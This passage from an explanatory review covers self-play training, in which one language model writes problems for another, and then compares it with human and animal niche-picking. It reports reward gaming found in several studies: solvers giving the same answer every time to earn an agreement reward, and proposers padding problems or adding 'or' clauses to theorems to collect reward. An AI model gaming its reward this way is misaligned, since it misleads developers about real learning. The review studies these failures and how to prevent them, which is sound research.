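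They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output. The table gives accuracy after training. The ranges show how accuracy varied with different rewards for the proposer.

| Screen | Solver earns reward for | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | 71% | 61% |
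| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | True output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Without the screen, the Python proposer wrote many programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which the computer listed the members of a set. In that setting, the solver learned nothing useful even when it was rewarded for the true output. Such programs cannot be written in the artificial language, and a solver with the same reward there stayed close to its starting accuracy.

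The reward for agreement failed in both languages, so ambiguous outputs cannot be the only cause. The easiest way for a solver to earn this reward is to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. In Python, the unscreened solvers reached almost complete agreement but almost no accuracy within about 200 steps. Pu and colleagues also found that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, so this reward gives more weight to bad data when it should give less.

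They then let a fraction of the invalid programs through. With 20 per cent let through, the solver still predicted 65 per cent of outputs correctly. With 40 per cent, its accuracy fell below 1 per cent, but its average over a broader mix of tasks was 33 per cent, slightly above where it began. The model had lost the skill it was practising and kept others, which is the reverse of specialization.

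Late in the runs with the strictest screen, fewer than 1 per cent of the proposer's problems entered the training pool. The solver learned quickly at first, then more slowly from old problems, and eventually stopped improving. Letting some invalid programs through did not help, even when the researchers waited until step 150 to do it.

### Giving the solver a tool

R-Zero cannot screen problems this way, because word problems can't be executed as code. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) keeps R-Zero's majority votes but lets the solver write and run code while it works on a problem. The proposer earns the usual reward for problems that divide the solver's answers, plus an extra reward each time the solver runs code, up to four times per problem. Problems with less agreement have a weaker effect on the solver's weights, because their majority answers are more likely to be wrong.

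After three rounds of training, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 58.2 per cent in mathematics, compared with 54.7 for R-Zero. The untrained model scored 49.2 per cent without the tool and 53.2 with it, so training itself added about 5 points. The problems also became harder and needed more code, with the average number of tool calls per problem rising from 1.65 in the first round to 2.60 in the third.

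These results don't rule out collapse. The reward encourages tool use, which could rise through longer calculations of the same kind. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model also improved for three rounds before it declined. A tool prevents arithmetic slips, but it doesn't help the model choose between two readings of an ambiguous question.

### Different words, the same reasoning

R-Zero's penalty for similar wording is supposed to keep its problems varied, but a proposer can avoid it without changing the reasoning. Suppose one problem describes chickens and rabbits with 20 heads and 56 legs, and another describes motorcycles and cars, 20 vehicles with 56 wheels. Both reduce to

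x + y = 20 and 2x + 4y = 56

with the solution x = 12 and y = 8. The two problems share few words, but a solver that can do one can do the other.

R-Diverse compares problems by their solutions. A language model converts each problem into a short Python program with neutral variable names, so the number of chickens in one problem and the number of motorcycles in another both become x. Another model then compares the programs by meaning, as Mishra does with the problems themselves. The measure depends on whether the first model converts each problem into code accurately, and it works better for mathematics than for subjects that are hard to express as code.

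The penalty for similar wording also applies only within a batch, so a proposer can abandon a kind of problem and return to it a round later without being penalized for similarity to the old examples. This resembles the cycle in rock-paper-scissors, where the remedy was to keep past opponents.

To measure such repetition, the R-Diverse researchers found the three earlier problems closest to each new one and asked GPT-4o whether any was equivalent to it. Under R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71 to 84 per cent, even as the penalty for similar wording fell. Some rise might be expected because each round adds earlier problems that a new one could match, but the share fell from 59 to 53 per cent in the researchers' own system, whose archive grew in the same way.

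That system penalizes a new problem for resembling both the closest earlier problem and the archive as a whole. It also draws 30 per cent of the solver's practice from old problems, to limit forgetting. The 4-billion-parameter model improved through all five rounds, to 52.6 per cent, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.5 per cent. The smaller model reached only 49.6 per cent without the memory of earlier rounds, and 50.5 per cent without the comparison of solutions. These results suggest that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline, although more than half of the new problems were still repeats.

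### A collapse between two rounds

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* shows more precisely when the narrowing happens. Its researchers ran a variant of R-Zero with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, three times at each size, for five rounds per run. They tracked the Vendi score, an estimate of the effective number of different kinds of problem. For a hundred problems, it ranges from 1 if they are all alike to 100 if they have nothing in common. They also estimated how much learnable structure the problems contained and how varied the proposer's word choices were.

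Nearly all of the decline in these measures came between the first and second rounds. A standard measure of word overlap stayed flat throughout, as did the share of problems that differed clearly in meaning from every earlier one. Even comparing meanings can therefore miss the change.

The problems were also becoming too easy. The average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 50 to 86 per cent for the smaller model and from 71 to 92 per cent for the larger one, well above the 70 per cent cutoff for training. In the last round, only 6.4 per cent of the larger model's problems passed the difficulty filter. A typical problem asked how many batches of 60 cookies someone must bake to get 60 cookies. Huang and colleagues had found problems getting harder, but they examined the problems that passed the filter, which can get harder while the rest get easier.

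The remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15 or 25 per cent of the tokens (words and parts of words) that the proposer can use, apart from those needed for formatting. The selection changes with every batch. A proposer that relies on one template often cannot produce part of it, and any fixed replacement may be blocked in a later batch. The table gives the solver's average score on six mathematics tests after the fifth round.

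| Tokens blocked | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| None | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% | 36.5% | 43.8% |

Blocking 25 per cent of the tokens improved the larger model by 4.4 points but made the smaller one worse by 1.8. The milder version improved the smaller model by one point. Blocking 25 per cent made the problems more varied at both sizes, so variety alone does not ensure that the solver learns more. The researchers think the smaller model has fewer other ways to express a problem when tokens are blocked.

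The 4.4-point gain also depends on a weak baseline. Without dropout, the larger model finished only half a point above its untrained score, whereas Huang and colleagues' version had gained 5.5 points after three rounds. The variant ran for longer and trained its solver on the proposer's own answers instead of the majority vote. Those answers were often wrong, as when one proposer wrote that someone with 50 dollars who spends 10 on ice cream has 50 left. By a separate model's count, the share of correct answers fell from 81 per cent in the first round to 38 per cent in the fifth, and dropout lowered it to 32.

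In a further test, to reduce the effect of wrong answers, the researchers took the larger model's problems from the last round, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a new 4-billion-parameter model on them. Its average score rose from 30.1 per cent to 41.3 per cent with the problems written under dropout, and to 38.2 per cent with the ordinary ones. The more varied problems were therefore better training material. But the new model still gained 8.1 percentage points from the collapsed curriculum, so the harm from a narrow curriculum depends partly on what the solver already knows.

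### Why the proposer narrows

A proposer may be gaming its reward. If a template reliably produces problems that the solver answers inconsistently, training makes the proposer more likely to use that template, whether or not the solver learns anything from it. Wei and colleagues describe problems that grow longer by adding story text but no new mathematical conditions. *Self-Guided Self-Play*, a 2026 system that had the same trouble, adds a third role to judge whether problems are relevant.

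Reward gaming does not easily explain the move toward easy problems. A proposer that exploited its reward well would write problems that split the solver's answers evenly. A problem on which 90 per cent of the answers agree earns only 0.2 under R-Zero's formula, and nothing under the variant used to test vocabulary dropout. The dropout researchers say that simple problems whose stated answers are wrong earn the most. But in their examples all ten solver answers agree, so those problems should earn nothing under their own formula.

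Their main explanation is that language has no outside rules to ensure that a written problem is difficult for a good reason. In Go, the rules determine which moves are legal and who wins, so a player can remain hard to beat only by playing well. The Python experiments support this explanation, since the model learned with a simple screen and collapsed without it. But rules that exclude meaningless tasks don't guarantee that the remaining ones are varied. The screened proposer still ran short of usable problems, and KataGo had serious gaps despite the fixed rules of Go.

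The proposer may also start out narrow, with a preference for familiar tasks. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* describes this preference and reports a test in which several models each wrote 1,000 requests without any examples. The requests differed markedly from model to model, and the two most varied sets, from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, had Vendi scores of only 12.0 and 11.1. Basing the requests on a collection of 175 existing tasks raised the score to 29.1, higher than the collection's own score of 20.0.

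These habits are more like dispositions than the lucky early successes that separated Colas and colleagues' robots, because they exist before the loop begins and influence which tasks the proposer writes. To show that the loop strengthens them, researchers would have to start it with several different models and check whether each increasingly favours the topics it preferred at the start. Familiarity alone cannot explain a sharp drop between the first round and the second, because the same habits were present from the start. Most plausibly, the proposer begins with a limited range, and training narrows it further because nothing in the reward preserves its variety.

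Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, attribute the limit to the scoring. If a fixed judge grades the solver's answers, the solver eventually improves until the judge can no longer tell better answers from worse ones. They therefore train the judge too, teaching it to prefer the solver's answers to the proposer's, and answers assembled from smaller steps to answers given in one go. Their system improved for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and another rival declined after two. The system had outside help, because its judge began as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, but it did better when the judge kept learning than when the judge was frozen.

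The proposer may not cause all of the solver's losses, since winner-take-all learning can narrow the range of problems a model solves even when it trains on a fixed list.

### Evidence from larger models

Most published tests use small models. The solvers described here have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and most have 4 or 8 billion. The effect of size within that range is mixed. Larger models gained more from Absolute Zero. They also declined later under R-Zero, and Huang and colleagues conclude that size delays the decline without preventing it. In the vocabulary dropout experiments, however, the loop without dropout helped the 4-billion-parameter model far more than the 8-billion-parameter one.

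The 2026 studies that include much larger models use them in other roles. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 wrote requests but did not train on them, so their scores measure how varied a large proposer's requests are at the start, not how repeated training would change them. Wei and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter model to identify the causes of a smaller solver's mistakes, which then guided the choice of new problems. An 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 58.2 per cent over nine tests with this help, and 57.4 per cent when a 4-billion-parameter model did the same job. Making the diagnosing model almost 60 times larger added less than a point, but this is little evidence of how a solver of that size would develop if it trained on its own problems.

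## Ways to keep a self-chosen curriculum broad

Using leagues of opponents, choosing a share of practice at random, and applying vocabulary dropout all help keep a curriculum from narrowing. Other remedies add a memory of what the curriculum has covered, an archive of the best example of each kind of problem, a fixed set of targets, or material from outside the loop.

### Counting visits to regions of mathematics

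Prism, Mishra's pairing of a proposer and a solver, rewards the proposer using the 128-region map from the first section. Each new problem counts as a visit to one region. These counts carry over between rounds, unlike R-Zero's penalty for similar wording.

Let p be the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, n the count for the problem's region and n̄ the average count over all regions. The proposer's reward is

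r = z(p) × (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄))

where z(p) = 1 − |p − 0.75|/0.4 if p is between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise. At the ideal difficulty, p is 0.75 and z(p) is 1, so the reward depends only on the region.

| Visits to the region | Reward at the ideal difficulty |
|---|---|
| None | 1 + 5 = 6.0 |
| Average | 1 + 5e^(−1) ≈ 2.8 |
| Three times the average | 1 + 5e^(−3) ≈ 1.25 |

Because the two factors multiply, a rare topic cannot make up for unsuitable difficulty. In an unvisited region, a problem that the solver always answers the same way earns nothing, and one with p = 0.5 earns 0.375 × 6 = 2.25, less than a problem of ideal difficulty earns in an average region. In the small model of practice, the bonus makes k negative for the proposer because each further problem on a favourite topic earns less.

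Mishra trained the same 4-billion-parameter model separately with Prism and R-Zero, for four rounds each, using the same training procedure for the solver. The last row of the table averages the scores he reported on seven mathematics tests.

| Measure | Untrained | R-Zero | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions in use, out of 128 | 89 | 65 | 107 |
| Entropy, out of 7 bits | 4.96 | 3.71 | 5.81 |
| Problems in the ten most common regions | 61.2% | 79.5% | 42.4% |
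| Average accuracy | 40.3% | 49.9% | 52.5% |

R-Zero's problems covered a narrower range than the untrained model's. A single region contained 951 of R-Zero's problems, and nearly all of these involved finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. Prism reversed this narrowing, and its solver scored higher than R-Zero's on all seven tests.

The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the improvement in coverage. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Prism's lead of 1.4 points amounts to seven problems. That lead also depends on the size of the bonus. When Mishra replaced the 5 in the formula with 1, the solver scored 78.3 per cent, and with 8 it scored 78.8 per cent, both below R-Zero's 79.6.

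The coverage figures have a different weakness, because Mishra measured coverage on the same map he used to reward it. Comparing the problems' solutions, as *R-Diverse* does, would be a more independent test. The map is also fixed and comes from human-written competition problems, so a proposer that invented a new kind of mathematics would earn no bonus for its novelty.

### Keeping the best example of each kind

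An archive preserves good problems, while a count only discourages repetition. The idea of an archive is older than language models that write problems. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a search method called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of quality, such as a robot's speed, and features of interest, such as height and weight. The features define a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on.

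The program starts with random designs and puts each in the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell, makes a random change to a copy of the design there, and tests the result. The new design goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

Designs compete only within a cell, so a fast, light robot cannot displace a slower, heavy one. This prevents the crowding out that occurs when skills share a network. A changed copy may also land in a different cell from its parent, so progress on one kind of robot can help with another. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together produced better designs in each cell than searching them separately.

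The archive preserves variety only in the traits its user chose to record. If the grid uses height and weight, two robots with the same height and weight compete for one place, even if they walk differently.

POET evolved its levels alongside a population of agents. DéjàQ, which Röpke and colleagues built to rewrite school mathematics problems, trains a single model and keeps an archive of problems sorted by setting, such as professional, economic or recreational. At each step, it picks a problem with high learnability and a setting whose current problem has low learnability. The model rewrites the chosen problem to fit that setting, then tries the new version several times. The new version replaces the setting's current problem only if its learnability is higher.

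To keep the archive fresh, the program rejects near-copies, lowers old learnability scores over time and periodically replaces some entries with clean problems from the original collection. It is also less likely to pick a problem that has already been rewritten many times.

The table gives accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model. The first two tests contain school problems like those in training, but with one or two added clauses.

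| Training | One added clause | Two added clauses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 62.6% | 68.0% |
| Random problems from the original collection | 63.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
| Selection by learnability, no rewriting | 64.2% | 46.4% | 63.2% |
| DéjàQ, new settings only | 84.1% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| DéjàQ, all kinds of rewriting | 83.7% | 65.5% | 69.6% |

DéjàQ beat the other training methods by a wide margin partly because those methods made the model worse. It scored more than 6 points above the untrained model on the first test and about 3 points above it on the second. Its 1.6-point gain on MATH-500 was well within the margin of error of about 4 points.

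The choice of categories may explain some of this pattern. A problem about a fog bank over a city and one about artificial fog in a laboratory have different settings but require the same calculation. The archive therefore guarantees varied stories, but how much the mathematics varies depends on how the model rewrites the problems. When only the settings changed, the model did no better on MATH-500 than it did without training.

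Röpke and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini to judge how many of the rewritten problems were invalid. When the untrained model did the rewriting, 22 per cent were invalid with new settings only and 44 per cent with all kinds of rewriting. With trained models, the figures were 36 and 37 per cent. Problems with higher learnability were less likely to be invalid when the untrained model wrote them, as the researchers had hoped, but more likely to be invalid when trained models did. Röpke and colleagues suggest that a stronger model has difficulty writing valid problems that still challenge it, so a larger share of the challenging ones are invalid. An archive that keeps the highest-scoring problem of each kind would then preserve invalid problems.

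### Aiming at theorems the solver cannot prove

A fixed set of target problems gives the proposer a reason to prefer one difficult problem to another. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used as targets 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prove as many of these theorems as possible. It starts with three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write proofs, which serve as a proposer, a solver and a judge called the Guide.

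For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer writes a simpler theorem that should help. The solver tries each target and each new theorem eight times. If s is the solver's success rate on a new theorem, the proposer's reward is

r = (1 − s) × Guide's score

The proposer's reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. The Guide rates a theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, then adds up to 2 points for a simple conclusion and 1 if no assumption is redundant. A very complex conclusion makes the whole score zero. For example, a theorem scores 6 if it gets 4 for relevance, 1 for a fairly simple conclusion and 1 for having no redundant assumptions. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

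After 200 rounds, the system had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could prove in four attempts at each. This is a large gain for the small model, but the comparison is uneven because the small model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each target and learned from its successes. A target counted as proved if any attempt produced a correct proof.

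The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets is more informative. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the results and estimated that Self-Guided Self-Play would eventually solve 7 per cent more targets than ordinary training. It also proved almost a tenth of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never proved, although it used about twice as many attempts.

Without the Guide, over 80 per cent of the proposer's theorems came to have "or" in their conclusions, compared with less than 10 per cent of the targets. The proposer's conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A statement of the form "A or B" is true if either part is true, so a proposer can lengthen a true theorem by adding "or" and another statement to its conclusion without making it false. Without the Guide, the solver had more theorems to learn from but proved fewer targets.

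Showing the proposer the targets mattered more than the Guide. Removing the Guide lowered the estimated final success rate only from 67.1 to 65.5 per cent, and the estimates are uncertain by about 1.1 points. When Bailey and colleagues also stopped showing the proposer the targets, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer still wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but they did not help the solver prove the targets.

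Freezing the proposer's weights prevents it from learning to exploit its reward. The version with a frozen proposer beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than both the full system and the version without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, so it had less useful practice.

The curriculum can also fail because of the solver. Under a different training method, the solver's answers lost almost all their variety, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, and the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared. Keeping a curriculum broad therefore depends partly on keeping the solver's attempts varied.

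### When a proposer reaches every theorem

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) represents mathematics as a network of theorems. Two theorems may be linked only if every prover of a given type has a similar success rate on both. The proposer starts with a theorem whose proof is known and moves at random to one of its neighbours, which the prover already has a fair chance of proving. The prover trains on the proofs it finds, and the proposer then moves on from that neighbour.

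Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover knows can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Their proof requires an infinite network of theorems with no bottlenecks, meaning that for any finite group of theorems, at least a fixed share of the line-ends at its members belong to lines that leave the group. It also requires that the prover make few enough errors on the theorems it trains on.

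Growth can be exponential without the prover reaching every theorem. For example, the prover could keep learning more complicated arithmetic and never reach geometry. The guarantee that it eventually explores the whole network requires different conditions. The network must be finite and connected, and it must be impossible to divide it into two groups so that every line runs from one group to the other. The proposer must also give every neighbour at least some minimum probability, which serves the same purpose as the random share of practice in CURIOUS. A proposer that has come to use only one template does not meet this last condition.

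Even with the guarantee, exploration can take a very long time. Suppose theorems form clusters of 1,000 in which all are neighbours, and each theorem also has one neighbour in each of three other clusters. A random step leaves the cluster with probability

3 / (999 + 3) ≈ 0.003

so the proposer needs 334 steps on average to get out. Chen and Li's improved proposer looks a few steps ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different places. Neighbours in the same cluster mostly lead back to one another, so it gives more weight to those outside. In a regular arrangement of such clusters, it leaves with a probability of about three quarters at each step.

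The theory assumes that the proposer can list the neighbours of any theorem, and Chen and Li do not test it on a language model. Their proposer also follows fixed rules and never learns from a reward, so the theory does not cover the drift toward "or" statements. It may still explain why the frozen proposer ran out of useful theorems. That proposer kept drawing on one fixed range, whereas the theory's proposer starts each step from something the prover has recently learned.

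### Documents and human examples

Outside material can supply topics that a model would seldom choose. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave a proposer 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. A solver then has to answer without seeing the passage. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver is right half the time.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance between the Sun and Earth. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which was stated in the text. Later it generated one about the distance between an imaginary planet with perfect eclipses and its star. The solver could answer that question only by comparing proportions. A fixed collection of documents can therefore yield harder questions as the solver improves.

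A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 43.9 per cent over 11 tests with the documents and 40.7 per cent without them. The documents provide answers as well as topics, so some of the gain may come from more accurate training data.

Training the proposer also helped. The solver reached 43.0 per cent when a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions, compared with 44.9 per cent for the full system in the same set of results. Like the frozen proposer in the Lean experiment, the larger model could not adjust to the solver's progress.

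The choice of documents affected what the solver became good at.

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None, untrained model | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Mathematics | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| General | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

When trained on mathematics documents alone, the solver gained 13 points in mathematics and only 2 in general reasoning. The same model learned more general reasoning from the other collections, so this result is close to specialization as defined in the first section. It came from the researchers' choice of documents, and there is no sign that an early strength of the model steered the training.

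*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, a modified version of R-Zero that uses much less outside material. Each time the proposer writes a new problem, it is shown between zero and five human-written ones, drawn from a random 1 or 5 per cent of a collection of 232,000 problems. When it is shown none, the proposer works as it does in R-Zero and can write problems that differ more from the examples.

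An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7 per cent over nine tests with R-Zero. With R-Few, it averaged 55.1 per cent using the smaller set of examples and 56.7 per cent using the larger one, compared with 56.0 per cent for a model trained on the entire collection. With 4 billion parameters, however, R-Few reached only 50.7 per cent, compared with 54.3 per cent for training on the entire collection. R-Few's solver also trains directly on the human problems, so the improvement over R-Zero does not come only from a broader proposer.

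Yu and colleagues measured how varied the problems were by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. Under R-Zero, this score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It later rose, but mainly because the problems had become much longer. Under R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable.

Human examples introduce a bias of their own. When Yu and colleagues took the examples from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject. Mathematics examples helped across the widest range of subjects, and the researchers found strong links between mathematics and physics and between business and economics. They see this as a useful way to steer a model, but Mishra considers it a drawback because it pulls the curriculum toward the topics that people chose.

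These systems are hard to rank because results for the same method vary widely between research groups. R-Zero averaged 49.9 per cent on seven mathematics tests in Mishra's experiments, but 45.0 per cent in those of Liu and colleagues, which used the same tests and starting model. This difference is larger than Prism's advantage over R-Zero, so only comparisons within a single study are informative.

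### Whether breadth needs an outside standard

Each of the tested systems relies on some outside idea of what a broad curriculum should contain. Prism uses a map of competition problems, and DéjàQ uses a hand-made list of settings. The documents in SPICE and the examples in R-Few come from people. Self-Guided Self-Play uses its targets, and Bailey and colleagues also read bad theorems and revised the Guide's instructions to score such theorems lower.

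This dependence exists because a solver's success rate can show that a problem is difficult, but not whether it belongs to a neglected subject or is merely convoluted. The proposer without targets wrote many theorems of the right difficulty, but they were useless for the researchers' purpose.

Chen and Li's work is the best argument that breadth needs no outside standard. They measure the diversity of a prover's knowledge by counting the theorems within a few steps of those it can already prove. No one has to list the branches of mathematics, because the connections depend on how well provers do on each theorem. The prover would still need a proof checker to determine what is true and some proved theorems to start from, but the proposer could then use the structure of the theorem network to choose what to propose next. Vocabulary dropout offers some practical support for this view, since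 it made problems more varied without any map of topics.

The weak point is the list of neighbours. A language model would probably have to suggest them, based largely on which theorems human writing treats as related. Theorems that are far apart in the network may also be of no interest to anyone. Variety alone is not enough, as the mixed results of vocabulary dropout show.

There is stronger evidence that a self-chosen curriculum needs an outside check on answers than that it needs an outside map of topics. In the Python experiments, the solver lost almost all its accuracy when nothing screened out invalid programs. No comparable experiment shows that a curriculum must narrow without a human map. Researchers could test whether it does by training a proposer with Chen and Li's measure and a proof checker, then using a map like Mishra's only at the end to see how much of mathematics the proposer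 had covered.

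## How far the comparison with human niche-picking holds

The comparison with people depends on whether they choose surroundings that then strengthen the traits that led them there. Roberts and colleagues tested this on 910 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. They filled in a personality questionnaire at 18, when most were still in education, and again at 26, when they also described their work.

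### Personality at 18 and work at 26

The questionnaire gave 14 personality scores, and the interviews gave seven measures of work, such as occupational status, power over colleagues and involvement in the job. For each of the 98 pairs of a trait and a work measure, the researchers calculated a selection effect, which is the correlation between the trait at 18 and the work at 26. They also calculated a change effect, which measures how well the work predicts the trait at 26 after allowing for the trait at 18. Effects of about 0.1 are small and those of about 0.3 are medium.

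| Trait and work measure | Selection effect | Change effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling mistreated by others, and occupational status | −0.32 | −0.17 |
| Liking to lead, and power at work | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Working hard, and involvement in the job | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Feeling mistreated by others, and freedom at work | −0.02 | 0.10 |

The first three pairs fit the corresponsive principle. For example, teenagers who felt mistreated tended to end up in lower-status jobs, and people in such jobs came to feel more mistreated than their earlier scores would predict. The last pair does not fit, because people with more freedom at work came to feel more mistreated, although feeling mistreated earlier had not led them to those jobs.

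The two effects agreed in 81 of the 98 pairs, or 83 per cent, and the correlation between them was 0.87. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a pair also counted as agreeing if neither effect was significant. The published coefficients suggest that about half of the agreements were of this kind. The pairs also overlap, since four of the 14 personality scores are combinations of the other ten.

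Measurement error can produce the same pattern. Suppose a trait never changes, but the questionnaire measures it imperfectly, so that a person's two scores correlate at ρ. If the first score correlates at r with a work measure, the work will appear to change the trait by

r × (1 − ρ) / (1 − r²)

With ρ at 0.8 and r at −0.32, the false change effect is about −0.07. It has the same sign as the selection effect, as the principle predicts, but is less than half the −0.17 in the table. For liking to lead and power at work, the false effect would be 0.02, compared with 0.20. Error of this size explains some of the agreement between the signs, but not the larger effects.

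The order of events is harder to establish, because Roberts and colleagues measured work and later personality at the same age. Someone who grew more confident at 23 might have won a promotion at 25 as a result. The participants also reported all the measures themselves.

Le, Donnellan and Conger (2012), in *Personality Development at Work*, studied part of this problem in up to 442 people from rural Iowa. They measured personality at about 18 and 28. Using descriptions of work from about two years before the second questionnaire, they compared four broad traits with income and five working conditions. The selection and change effects had the same sign in 20 of the 24 pairs of trait and work measure, and the correlation between them was 0.76.

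This figure is also 83 per cent, but it measures how often the signs agree, which they would do half the time by chance. They would agree more often if people who describe themselves favourably also describe their jobs favourably, so Le and colleagues had parents rate the teenagers too. The parents' ratings also predicted later work, and allowing for school grades and family background made little difference. This strengthens the evidence for selection, but the evidence for change still depends on people's own accounts of their jobs and their later personalities.

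The evidence is more mixed when outsiders rate the jobs. In *Longitudinal Transactions Between Personality and Occupational Roles* (2014), Denissen, Ulferts and colleagues asked students and labour-market experts what personality each occupation demands, then followed German workers for about four years. Personality predicted which jobs people entered, both among 640 beginners and among 2,854 people who changed occupation. Jobs appeared to change personality mainly among the 4,137 people who stayed in the same occupation. The two effects matched for some traits and groups but not for others.

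### When the match fails

In *How Our Work Influences Who We Are*, Woods, Edmonds and colleagues (2020) studied 596 people in Hawaii over about 50 years. Teachers rated the participants' personalities in primary school. The participants reported their occupations at about age 50 and described their own personalities at about 58. The researchers scored each occupation on six dimensions, including how much it involves investigation, art or helping people.

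Only openness, meaning curiosity and imagination, followed the corresponsive principle. More open children were somewhat more likely to do investigative or artistic work (both correlations 0.12), and people in such work were more open later. But childhood openness had only tiny effects on adult openness through work (0.02 and 0.01). Conscientious children also tended to enter particular kinds of work, but this work had no matching effect on their conscientiousness.

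Other changes occurred without any matching selection. People in jobs that involved helping others were more outgoing, more agreeable and less anxious at 58, although outgoing or agreeable children had been no more likely to enter those jobs. Woods and colleagues suggest that people often take a job for reasons unrelated to personality, such as money or opportunity, and then adjust to its demands. The long gap in the data allows another explanation, because a child who became agreeable at 15 and chose nursing at 20 would look the same as someone who became agreeable through nursing.

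Wood and Harms (2017), in *Evidence of Non-Corresponsive Causal Relationships Between Personality Traits and Social Power*, argue more directly against treating the principle as general. They followed 181 members of American student fraternities and sororities for a year and measured each member's power by asking the others how much influence that person had. Powerful members tended to be assertive, but kindness and cooperation predicted who gained power during the year better than assertiveness did. Power seemed to make people more assertive, though the evidence for this was weak.

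The traits that bring people power may therefore differ from the traits that power strengthens. Wood and Harms note that these members already knew one another, and that assertiveness may matter more when a group first forms. They also note that anxious people are more likely to enter psychotherapy, which usually makes them less anxious. A task picker that always assigns an agent's weakest skill is similar, because the weakness leads to training that should reduce it.

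Wood and Harms conclude that the result depends on which behaviour the surroundings reward. Sales jobs attract outgoing people and pay them for being outgoing, whereas therapy rewards behaviour opposite to the traits that lead people to choose it.

Age may matter too. Beam and Sharp tested their distinction between maintaining and intensifying traits on Swedish twins aged 36 to 91. Maintenance generally described differences within families in anxiety, sociability and openness better than intensification did. The studies that most strongly support the corresponsive principle followed people from 18 into their late twenties, when many were starting their first full-time jobs. Plausibly, choices can widen differences while people are settling into adult life and mostly preserve them afterwards, but a single study following the same people throughout would test this better.

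### Identical animals that become different

Studies of people cannot easily separate inherited dispositions from chance, because even identical twins are only two individuals, but biologists can raise dozens of genetically identical animals. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* annotates a 2013 study by Freund and colleagues, who kept 40 inbred female mice in one large, multi-level enclosure for three months. Twenty antennas recorded where each mouse went, and the researchers used the entropy of its movements to measure how evenly it spread its time over the enclosure.

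The mice became less alike. The variance of their cumulative scores, a measure of how widely the mice differed, was 22 times as large at the end as in the first period. Some of this growth comes from adding up four periods. Even if every mouse had kept exactly the same habits, each difference would have become four times as large and the variance 16 times as large. More importantly, a mouse's early score did not reliably predict how its roaming would develop, and new differences had largely replaced the original ones.

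Mice that roamed more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation. *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* leaves open whether the new neurons help cause the differences in behaviour. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 identical mice in a rich enclosure with 40 in standard cages, and found that the rich enclosure increased variability in only some traits.

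The Amazon molly, an all-female fish species, shows a different pattern. Its young are clones of their mothers and need no parental care. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, put 26 newborn mollies into separate, identical tanks and photographed them every three seconds during the day for ten weeks. On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in hourly swimming speed. Neither body size nor the identity of the mother explained these differences. The early differences predicted behaviour ten weeks later, and the gaps between individuals gradually grew.

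Laskowski and colleagues interpret this widening as a possible sign of positive feedback, in which a fish's behaviour affects its body or experience in ways that reinforce the behaviour. The mollies fit the corresponsive pattern better than the mice do, since an early difference lasted and grew. But each fish lived alone in an identical tank, so it had little chance to choose different surroundings. Company does not seem to be necessary for individual differences either. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) found that mollies with more social experience varied as much as those with less.

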